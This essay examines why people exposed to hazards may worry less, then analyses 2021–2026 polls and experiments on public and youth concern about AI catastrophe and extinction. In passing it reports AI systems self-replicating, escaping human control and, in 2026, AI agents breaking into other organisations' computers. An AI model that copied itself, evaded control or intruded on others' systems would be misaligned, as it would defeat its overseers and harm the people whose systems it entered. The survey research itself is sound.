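People who live near a nuclear reactor often seem calmer about it than people farther away. In 1978 Rainer Maderthaner, Harry Otway and two colleagues reported that people in Vienna who lived closest to a research reactor judged it less risky than people farther away did. Karen Parkhill and colleagues interviewed people near two British nuclear power stations, Bradwell and Oldbury, and reported in 2010 that residents mostly treated the station as an ordinary part of the place, although a news report, for example, could suddenly make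 it frightening again.

People more exposed to floods can perceive more risk than others do and still underestimate it. Wouter Botzen and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Dutch homeowners for a 2009 article. Those who lived near a main river or on low ground generally thought, correctly, that their risk was higher. But people in areas not protected by a dike tended to underestimate theirs.

The people who live below dams and worry little about them also differ from those who fight plans for a gas terminal near their homes. The dam already exists, but the terminal is only proposed, so its opponents have had no uneventful years to reassure them and may still be able to stop it. They also didn't choose to live beside it. Similarly, in 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the only candidate site for the country's most radioactive waste, and most Nevadans opposed the plan.

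Groups with little say over hazards often rate them as riskier than other groups do. In a survey of 1,512 Americans that James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz published in 1994, white men rated risks lower than women and people of other races did. Black and Hispanic Americans breathe more polluted air on average than white Americans, so the more exposed groups were also more worried. About 30 percent of the white men accounted for most of the difference by giving especially low ratings. They tended to have more education and higher incomes, and Flynn and his colleagues suggested that such men see less risk because they control many hazardous technologies and benefit from them.

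In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens offered a theory of why people in dangerous jobs might ignore the danger. They cited interviews in which workers who handled benzene, which can cause leukaemia, denied working with dangerous chemicals. In their model, fear is unpleasant and people have some control over what they believe, so a worker may persuade himself that his job is safe.

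Suppose a worker would find staying afraid as bad as losing $500. Later his employer offers safety goggles for $100, which would save him an average of $400 in injuries. If he admits the danger, he will buy the goggles and gain $300, but he will also suffer $500 worth of fear. Deceiving himself therefore leaves him $200 better off than admitting the danger, even though he won't buy the goggles. A law that made him buy them would leave him another $300 better off, although he would consider it pointless.

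This shows how denial could benefit workers, but it doesn't measure how many are in denial. In a study published in 1984, Viscusi and Charles O'Connor asked chemical plant workers to imagine handling a new substance and showed them its warning label. Workers who saw labels for asbestos or TNT rated their jobs as much more dangerous and wanted considerably more pay. The question was hypothetical, but these workers evidently didn't dismiss every warning.

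### Why exposed people might worry less

People close to a hazard might worry less about it for at least four reasons. A single survey can't easily tell these explanations apart, because each predicts that exposed people will give lower ratings. Following people over time, or changing one thing in an experiment, can help.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| People who worry less choose the exposure | They worried less before it began, and exposure itself changes little |
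| Benefits lower perceived risk | Worry falls when the benefit grows, even if exposure stays the same |
| Harmless experience reassures | Worry falls gradually over uneventful years, even among people who had no choice, and rises after an accident |
| Denial relieves anxiety | Worry falls as soon as people commit themselves, especially if they can't leave, and they avoid information about the danger |

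Choice clearly matters for smoking. In a 2009 study, Anna Song and colleagues followed 395 ninth-grade students in California. Those who saw the least long-term risk in smoking were about 3.6 times as likely to start as those who saw the most. The researchers measured these beliefs before the students started, so the students can't have adopted them to excuse a habit. *Perceived risks and benefits of cigarette smoking among Nepalese adolescents* also found that teenagers who saw less harm and more benefit in smoking were more open to it, although a single survey can't show which came first. Choice seems to matter for coastal homes too. Laura Bakkensen and Lint Barrage went door to door in Rhode Island and concluded that people buy homes on the coast partly because they worry less about floods and partly because they value the coast more.

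Benefits can lower perceived risk without any change in exposure. In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Reading that a technology had large benefits tended to lower the risk people saw in it, although they had read nothing about its risks. This could also explain part of the link between perceived usefulness and low perceived risk in surveys about AI.

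Experience can make a hazard seem less dangerous, as it does with driving. Slovic and colleagues observed that bad drivers make trip after trip without an accident, which seems to prove that they are skilful, while the news shows them accidents that happen to other people. But drivers choose to drive, so dangers that people don't choose provide better evidence. Bonnie Halpern-Felsher and colleagues found in 2001 that young people who had been through a natural disaster thought such a disaster was less likely to harm them than others did. They presumably hadn't chosen the disaster or gained anything from it, so the most likely explanation is that they had come through it unhurt. People who learned about gambles by experience also gave too little weight to rare losses.

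A study at a Canadian racetrack gives the clearest sign that commitment alone can change a belief. In 1968 Robert Knox and James Inkster reported asking 69 people who were about to place a bet, and 72 who had just placed one, how likely their horse was to win. On a seven-point scale, those about to bet gave an average rating of 3.5, and those who had just bet gave 4.8. The second group had learned nothing new about the horses, so their ratings were probably higher because they wanted to feel that they had chosen well. But feeling hopeful about a horse is different from feeling calm about a danger, and none of the studies of neighbours and workers above measured how people's worries changed at the moment they committed themselves.

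### Do teenagers feel invulnerable?

In 1993 Marilyn Quadrel, Fischhoff and William Davis found that teenagers were no more prone than adults to think themselves invulnerable, although adults often assume that this belief is why teenagers take risks. *Risk perception differences between adolescents and adults* compared high-school students with 160 parents, using Weinstein's method, and found that the teenagers were less optimistic than the parents about avoiding illness and injury. But the teenagers saw less danger than their parents did in trying something risky once or doing it occasionally, much like the smokers in Oregon.

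Teenagers can also greatly overestimate a risk to themselves. In *Non-Smoking Male Adolescents' Reactions to Cigarette Warnings*, 38 percent of the boys said they would have a "high chance" of getting lung cancer if they started smoking at least once a week, and another 21 percent said they would be "almost certain" to get it.

In 2000 Fischhoff and colleagues reported that 15- and 16-year-old Americans in a national survey put their chance of dying before age 20 at nearly 20 percent on average. The true chance was well under 1 percent. But many answered 50 percent, as some people do when they have no idea, so the high average doesn't show that most teenagers expected to die young.

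### Who is most exposed to an AI catastrophe?

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to consider 24 AI risks over the next five years. The researchers also asked them who would suffer most from AI and who should prevent the harm.

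In the full study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts rated vulnerability from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). For nearly all the risks, the median rating was 4 or 5 for people who use AI and for members of the public who don't use it but are affected by it. Developers typically received 3 or 4. Companies that provide computing power and data received 2 for most risks, although the experts thought them more vulnerable to cyberattacks and environmental harm.

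The ratings of responsibility were very different. On a scale where 5 meant primarily responsible, the experts gave governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI a median of 4 or 5 for most risks, and usually gave the affected public 2 or 3. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The researchers noted that this division is normal in other industries. Airline passengers, for example, don't inspect the engines. But aviation has mandatory standards and liability rules that give companies a reason to protect passengers, and the researchers considered such rules undeveloped or absent for AI.

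The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or spreading copies of themselves. It fell to 12 percent if they took cost-effective precautions. The study also counted large financial losses as catastrophes, so these figures aren't estimates of the chance that AI will kill very many people. The risks also overlap, so readers can't add the percentages. The researchers warned that small changes in how they defined each level of harm could have moved some risks above or below 10 percent.

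The study doesn't show whether the most vulnerable people rate the danger lower, because it recorded experts' views of the public, not the public's own views. Its vulnerability ratings cover everyday harms, such as fraud and lost privacy, as well as mass death. It rated developers as organisations, which are vulnerable to lawsuits, new regulations and damage to their reputation, although their employees would also die if AI killed everyone.

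A person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe hardly depends on whether they use AI every day, work in a job that AI might replace or work for a company that develops it. If AI developers turned out to be less worried than the public, greater exposure therefore couldn't be the reason. They could worry less because they gain more from AI and have worked with more harmless systems. But some people join AI companies because they fear a catastrophe and want to prevent it, so career choice could make developers either more or less worried than the public.

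The young have more years of life to lose, but they also differ from older people in their education, their experience of AI and the news they follow. If they worried less than older people about an AI catastrophe, we couldn't tell from age alone which of these differences was responsible.

Whether worry rises or falls with exposure is much easier to study for smoking than for an AI catastrophe, because a pack-a-day smoker and a nonsmoker run very different risks of lung cancer. If everyone has the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, researchers have no differences in exposure to compare with people's worries. A survey can still compare people who use AI with people who don't, but that measures the effect of using AI rather than of being in greater danger. A smaller catastrophe, such as an attack on one country's power grid, would threaten the people who live there much more than people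 elsewhere, so researchers could compare how much the two groups worry about it.

Extinction also rules out the usual optimistic bias, in which people think their own risk is lower than other people's. If Mara thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will kill most people before she retires, she can still imagine that she will survive. But if she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will kill everyone by then, she can't consistently think her own chance of being killed is lower. She can only reassure herself by deciding that extinction is less likely.

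Denial and uneventful years could still make people underestimate the risk of extinction. But they could affect everyone at once, in which case comparing more and less exposed people would not reveal the underestimate.

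## Whether young people worry less about AI catastrophe

People who think the young underestimate the danger of AI usually assume that young people worry about it less than older people do. Most surveys of young people can't test this, because their questions are about AI in general or about jobs. A graduate who can't find work may resent AI without expecting it to kill anyone, and a programmer who enjoys using it every day may fear that a later version will escape human control.

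### Concern about AI in general

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. These are the percentages who said they were more concerned:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
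| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The last row comes from a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that this was the first time most adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI. The share who felt this way was 20 points lower among them than in the oldest group in 2024. By 2026 it was only 4 points lower, which Pew treats as level, and it was higher than among people aged 50 to 64. The belief that young Americans are relaxed about AI was fairly accurate in 2024 but is now out of date.

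The change looks much the same if "young" means 18 to 34. In a 37-country study, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that the share of Americans in that age group who were mainly concerned rose from 40 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, while the share held steady or fell among older people.

In most other countries in the study, people aged 50 and over are still more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI, while the younger group is more likely to be mainly excited or equally concerned and excited. In all 36 countries where Pew could compare ages, under-35s were also more likely to have heard or read a lot about AI. In Spain, 67 percent of them had, compared with 16 percent of people aged 50 and over. But a few countries are changing as America did. In Sweden, the share of under-35s who were mainly concerned rose from 24 to 45 percent in a single year, overtaking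 the older group, whose share rose from 36 to 43 percent.

Which age group seems more worried also depends on the question. YouGov (2026) asked American adults that spring to choose words for their feelings about AI, and 39 percent of those under 30 chose "concerned", compared with 53 percent of those aged 65 and over. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults that June and July, 47 percent of the under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30 percent of the oldest group. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reported more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over.

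These results don't necessarily conflict, since an older person can feel uneasy about AI without predicting that it will harm the country within ten years. Young people also seem more optimistic about AI's economic effects. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 45 percent of adults under 30 thought AI would probably bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of those aged 45 and over.

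### Concern about jobs

Young Americans have become more pessimistic about jobs too. Pew found that 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024. Among those aged 65 and over, 63 percent expected this. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University also found that Gen Z, the youngest adult generation, was the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had already lost a job to AI, although research suggests that the true share is smaller.

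The most pessimistic people aren't always the most worried about themselves. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 69 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on employment. But a few months earlier, only 29 percent were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours. Among people who were working, about 33 percent of those under 30 were worried, compared with 48 percent of those aged 30 to 49 and 40 percent of those aged 50 to 64. Young workers may worry less because they expect to change jobs soon anyway.

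King's College London surveyed 1,000 university students, 1,000 people aged 16 to 29, 500 employers and 2,000 members of the public for a British tracker of attitudes to AI. The Guardian's *Third of university students in Great Britain think AI job losses will cause social unrest* (2026) reported that 34 percent of the students and 22 percent of the public thought AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. Yet 52 percent of male students thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24 percent of the public.

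Riots over unemployment could be deadly, but they wouldn't be an AI catastrophe unless they killed very many people. Someone who predicts such riots may be picturing AI that does exactly what its owners want, more cheaply than a person would. That is almost the opposite of losing control of AI, so a fear of riots is weak evidence that someone fears losing control.

### What teenagers and students say

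Pew surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). Twenty-six percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 15 percent expected a negative effect on themselves. Older people are also more likely to expect harm to society than to themselves, so the teenagers' answers may not reflect youthful optimism. In YouGov's spring poll, 44 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society and 30 percent expected it to be bad for their own lives. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 44 and 26 percent.

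Pew also asked the teenagers to explain their answers in their own words. Among those who expected AI to harm society, about a third mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking and creativity, and a quarter mentioned jobs. Only about one in ten, or less than 3 percent of all the teenagers, called AI a threat or open to misuse. One girl thought the wrong person could turn AI against humans. Others may have shared her fear without mentioning it, particularly if they expected AI to do more good than harm.

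Far more teenagers express concern when a pollster names the danger. In the summer of 2024, the Center for Youth and AI, an advocacy group run by young people, and YouGov surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 18. TIME reported that 47 percent were concerned that advanced AI could escape human control, compared with 59 percent for misinformation and 58 percent for deepfakes.

Harvard undergraduates gave similarly mixed answers that spring. In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), about 40 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But when the students described their biggest concerns in their own words, 44 of the 134 answers were about job losses and only nine about extinction.

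The Harvard results may overstate how concerned students in general were. Of the 326 who replied, 273 passed a reading check, and computer science students made up a larger share of this group than of the college. Two of the four authors also belonged to a student group working on AI safety. And students could agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority without thinking extinction likely.

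These three surveys show that many young people are concerned about losing control of AI or about extinction, at least when asked. But no older people answered the same questions, so the surveys don't show whether young people are less concerned than older people.

### Extinction, age by age

Two YouGov polls of American adults allow a comparison between age groups. In spring 2026, YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". An earlier poll, YouGov (2025), asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list that included "robots / artificial intelligence". The table gives the results, with the number of people in each group in brackets. The margins of error are approximate and assume that weighting the sample added as much uncertainty to each age group as to the whole sample.

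| Poll and answer | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% ± 7 (282) | 43% ± 7 (295) | 48% ± 7 (312) | 44% ± 9 (209) |
| Same question: very concerned | 15% | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| Same question: not at all concerned | 8% | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| Same question: not sure | 22% | 19% | 16% | 15% |
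| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025: chose AI as one of the likeliest causes of extinction | 21% ± 6 (293) | 18% ± 6 (268) | 15% ± 5 (351) | 11% ± 5 (216) |

The first row shows almost no difference between the youngest and the oldest, but the groups are too small to rule out a substantial one. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for the whole sample. For the 282 people under 30, chance alone gives a margin of

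1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 282) ≈ 5.8 points,

and weighting raises it to about 7.4. The margin for the difference between two groups is larger again. People under 30 were 1 point less likely to be concerned than people aged 65 and over, give or take 11 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 12 points less to 10 points more. A pollster who wanted to detect a gap of 5 points would need about 1,250 people in each group.

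The young were also a little more likely to be unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, 55 percent of the under-30s and 52 percent of the oldest group were concerned. The under-30s were the least likely to say they were not concerned at all, by a gap just large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance. But a table with this many numbers will often contain one or two such gaps.

The same poll contains some evidence that young people do worry less about AI being misused. Among the under-30s, 37 percent were very concerned about AI leading to "the creation of harmful weapons", compared with 51 percent of those aged 65 and over. Such weapons would include engineered pathogens, although many people may have thought of drones. But young people may just choose the strongest answer less often. They were also much less likely to be very concerned about AI replacing human jobs (41 against 61 percent),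 though they presumably care about jobs. If so, it is notable that the gap was only 2 points for extinction.

The 2025 poll shows the clearest difference between age groups, and it goes against the usual claim that young people worry less. AI was chosen as a likely cause of extinction by 21 percent of under-30s and 11 percent of the oldest group, a 10-point difference with a margin of error of about 8 points. The young didn't simply choose more items, since both groups chose about two on average. Some of their answers may have been jokes, because 6 percent of them chose a zombie apocalypse and none of the oldest group did. Even if all of these people also chose AI as a joke, 15 percent of under-30s would have chosen it seriously, still slightly more than in the oldest group.

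### Age, generation and timing

If 25-year-olds and 70-year-olds answer differently, the reason may be their age or their generation. Someone who is 25 in 2026 is at an early stage of life, but also belongs to a generation that first used chatbots as students. She may still dislike AI at 70 if she dislikes it now because it spoiled her first job search, but if she ignores the risk because she is young, she may stop ignoring it as she gets older.

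Repeating the survey doesn't fully solve this. Comparing people who were 25 in 2021 with people who were 25 in 2026 holds age constant, but the two groups were born in different years and had seen different news. Following people born in 1996 from 2021 to 2026 holds their generation constant, but by the end they are five years older and ChatGPT has appeared. Age equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth, so researchers can't change one of the three and keep the other two fixed.

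In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. Over those two years, about a sixth of that group turned 30, and new 18-year-olds replaced them. This turnover could explain the whole rise only if almost nobody who left was concerned and almost everybody who joined was. Many young adults must therefore have changed their minds. Whatever changed them didn't affect all age groups in the same way, since concern fell by 9 points among people aged 50 to 64.

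Opinions about extinction may have changed just as fast. The 2026 poll in the table was taken before the summer's reports of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers and the widely reported warnings in September. That month, YouGov reported that concern about AI ending humanity had risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals since 2023, but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent.

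Young Americans are more often liberal than older ones, so political differences could now create an age gap in concern. The gap would probably be small. If 40 percent of the young and 25 percent of the old were liberal, and everyone else answered as conservatives do, about 51 percent of the young and 48 percent of the old would be concerned. A poll of 1,100 people couldn't detect that difference.

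### Use, knowledge and years ahead

The usual explanation for why young people would worry less about AI is that they use it more. People who use AI more are less negative about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of heavy users. Among under-30s, 37 percent were heavy users and 15 percent hadn't used AI in the past month, compared with 21 percent and 34 percent of the oldest group.

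If people's answers depended only on how much they use AI, about 38 percent of the under-30s and 42 percent of the oldest group would have expected a negative effect. This estimate gives every non-user, light user and heavy user the average answer for that kind of user. The actual figures were 47 and 30 percent, so something else about the young makes them more negative, and it outweighs any reassurance they get from using AI. We can't tell from the survey whether using AI reassures people, because those who dislike AI may avoid it. The survey also asked about AI's effect on the country, not about extinction.

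Knowledge may have the opposite effect. In the 2025 poll, 30 percent of adults under 30 told YouGov that they understood the issues surrounding AI "a great deal", compared with 3 percent of those aged 65 and over, though some no doubt overstated their understanding. At Harvard, students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely than others to agree that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. They may have learned about the risk in class or chosen the class because they already took AI seriously.

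Young people also have more years ahead of them in which a catastrophe could happen, so their total risk is larger. If people worried only about their own deaths, the young should be clearly more worried than the old, but the 2026 poll does not show that they are. A critic could take this as evidence that young people underestimate the danger to themselves.

But the question was about the end of the human race and set no deadline. A woman of 70 can worry as much for her grandchildren as a student does for herself, and both could sensibly give the same probability that it will ever happen. A better test would be to ask people for the chance of an AI catastrophe within their own lifetimes. Consistent respondents would give higher numbers the younger they were. If 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds gave the same number, either the young would be underestimating their risk compared with the old, or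 the old overestimating theirs.

These influences could also cancel out. If heavy AI use made young people 10 percentage points less likely to worry about extinction, and having more years ahead made them 10 points more likely to, a poll would show no difference between young and old. The critics would still be right that using AI reduces worry. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare heavy users with non-users of the same age, and ideally follow both groups from before the heavy users started using AI.

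### Do the young underestimate the risk?

None of these polls asked people of different ages for a percentage, so they can't show whether young people give lower probabilities than experts do. The 2026 poll doesn't support the weaker claim that young people are less concerned about extinction than older people, although it could have missed a gap of up to about 11 points.

The claim that the young in particular underestimate the risk is weakest when it is about how AI ranks against other threats. In the 2025 poll, AI came third among the causes of extinction that under-30s thought likeliest, behind nuclear war and climate change. It came fifth among people aged 30 to 44 and 45 to 64, and seventh among those aged 65 and over, who chose it less often than "the bees dying out". The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert attributed about 30 percent of the risk of losing a tenth of humanity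 to AI if AI progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid. At 30 percent, AI would rank in the top three, since at most two other causes could be larger. At two-thirds, it would rank first. By this benchmark, under-30s rank AI about right or somewhat too low, and all older groups rank it too low. The comparison is rough, since losing a tenth of humanity is not extinction, and it doesn't show how AI ranks against everyday worries such as rent or exams.

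Young people may also do less about the risk than their beliefs imply. Most of what they reported doing in these surveys concerned their careers. Nearly two-thirds of the American teenagers surveyed in 2024 considered AI when planning theirs, and 55 percent of the Harvard students said it had changed how they thought about their future work. Choosing a career that AI is less likely to take over is a sensible response to the risk of unemployment, but it does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. To show that the young fall further short of their beliefs than the old do, researchers would have to ask people of every age how likely they think a catastrophe is and what they have done about it.

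## Whether stated worry brings attention and action

Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that she is very concerned about AI ending humanity without having thought about it all year. A poll that names the danger can't show how much attention she gives it or what she would do about it. To find out whether people rank an AI catastrophe too low, or do less about it than their own beliefs imply, researchers have to look at what people mention unprompted and how they behave.

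### What people fear when nobody mentions AI

The simplest way to measure salience, meaning how readily a hazard comes to mind, is to ask an open-ended question. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked American and Dutch respondents to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7 percent of the Americans and 11 percent of the Dutch named AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults a similar question about the next 100 years and estimated that 9 percent of the public would name AI. The table compares the British answers with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people picked up to three causes from a list.

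| Cause of extinction | Named in answer to an open question | Picked from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

People usually gave three answers to the open question but picked only about two items from the list, so we would expect most causes to score higher in the open question. AI scored only about half as high there as it did on the list. It made up roughly 3 percent of all the open answers, compared with 8 or 9 percent of the choices from the list. Nuclear weapons also scored lower in the open question, probably because many people just wrote "war". Three-quarters named war or weapons of mass destruction in some form.

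Rethink Priorities suggested that people may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out because it sounds silly, in which case more people think of AI than the 9 percent who named it.

People who leave AI off a list of three may still think it a substantial risk. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. Someone who gave AI 15 percent would still leave it off the list if they gave nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic 20 percent each.

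Asteroids are a better test of whether people rank AI too low, because their risk has a firmer benchmark. The tournament forecasters' 0.38 percent for AI is 3,800 times Ord's estimate of one in a million for an asteroid. Yet almost three times as many Britons named cosmic events as named AI, though that category also included solar flares. Their order would be right only if the forecasters' figure were thousands of times too high. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, the forecasters' good record on other questions can't rule out an error that large. But anyone who trusts the forecasters even roughly has to conclude that the British public ranked AI too low.

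Americans made the same choice in YouGov's August 2025 poll, which also used a list. AI came fifth with 16 percent, behind asteroids with 22 percent. The under-30s were the only age group to put AI ahead of asteroids, by 21 to 13 percent. People aged 65 and over chose asteroids more than twice as often as AI.

A low rank can also reflect what else a person fears. In that poll, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats chose AI, although Democrats have usually been more concerned than Republicans when YouGov asks about AI directly. The likely reason is that 56 percent of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans.

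### Does one worry push out another?

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which Elke Weber developed in the 1990s, holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so they worry less about one problem when another becomes more pressing. It resembles the "finite reservoir of concern" that Kunreuther and Slovic had described earlier. Weber and Lorraine Whitmarsh both found evidence that the 2008 recession had displaced concern about climate change.

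The COVID-19 pandemic provided a harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Their answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly, and their answers to the fourth fell by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale. But the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 percent. A war or a recession could likewise make people talk less about AI without making them think it was safer.

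Worry may spread from one danger to another, an effect psychologists call affect generalisation. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) contrasts this idea with the finite pool of worry and describes the evidence as mixed.

Critics who complain that talk about extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation, assume something like a finite pool of worry. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present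 harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which had more participants, the rating rose slightly, by an amount well within chance. Worry about catastrophe may also have spread to present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines raised the rating of AI's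 capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, but the effect in the third was smaller and could have been due to chance.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop worrying about bias and misinformation, at least for the next few minutes. But participants can rate every danger highly, while a newspaper has only one front page and a regulator has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the Zurich result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas and funding.

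The participants considered present harms much more likely than existential ones but rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they were thinking of everyone dying. As in the German survey, people's ratings varied very little with the scale of the loss.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Talk of extinction may fail to move people even if it doesn't distract them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigners who want the public to press for AI regulation should talk about concrete harms instead. In their June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several well-publicised warnings about extinction, then rose in August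 2025 following news reports that a teenager had killed himself after confiding in a chatbot.

They then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving everything a high score.

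The messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six.

Trippenbach and his colleagues offered three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, they find exponential growth hard to grasp, and they engage more readily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledged having no direct experimental evidence for any of these in the case of AI.

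The test shows which messages people preferred, but not how many people any message would persuade to act. Some of the 18 messages would rank low whether all of them or none of them made people want to act. The researchers also did not check whether anyone signed a petition. In their focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the threat with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

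One unpopular message can also strongly affect a whole theme's score. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real considerably lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst equally often. The results for weapons of mass destruction also complicate the conclusion, because these messages did better than those about existential risk even though an attack with such weapons could be an AI catastrophe. People may be put off more by how abstract a danger seems than by how many people it would kill.

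Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, as the researchers recognised. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack on the United States, affected public opinion although no such war had happened. The researchers replied that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If this is right, smaller incidents might make an AI catastrophe easier to imagine. The researchers ran their test before the incidents of 2026.

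### An evening at Harvard

An hour of argument may persuade people more than a short message does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised objections, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views at the start and end.

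About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent.

The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change, since the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. When people choose between ranges, the median can only stay put or jump to another range, so a few people moving up can shift it by 20 points. Sixty-one percent of the audience gave the same answer both times, while 29 people raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Most of the movement came from people who knew less about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate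 and two lowered it.

People who attend a talk on why AI may kill everyone are not typical, so their estimates are weak evidence of what the public believes. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the researchers' question didn't assume unimpeded development.

The talk might also change the public's views by more or less than it changed this audience's. The audience may have been unusually open to Soares's argument, or may have already agreed with so much of it that there was little left to persuade them of. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if those he failed to persuade were more likely to leave early, the results exaggerate his effect. Some respondents may also have given the answer they thought he wanted. A fairer test would invite people at random, have half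 of them attend a talk on another subject, and survey everyone again a few months later.

### The breaches and warnings of 2026

Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 percent.

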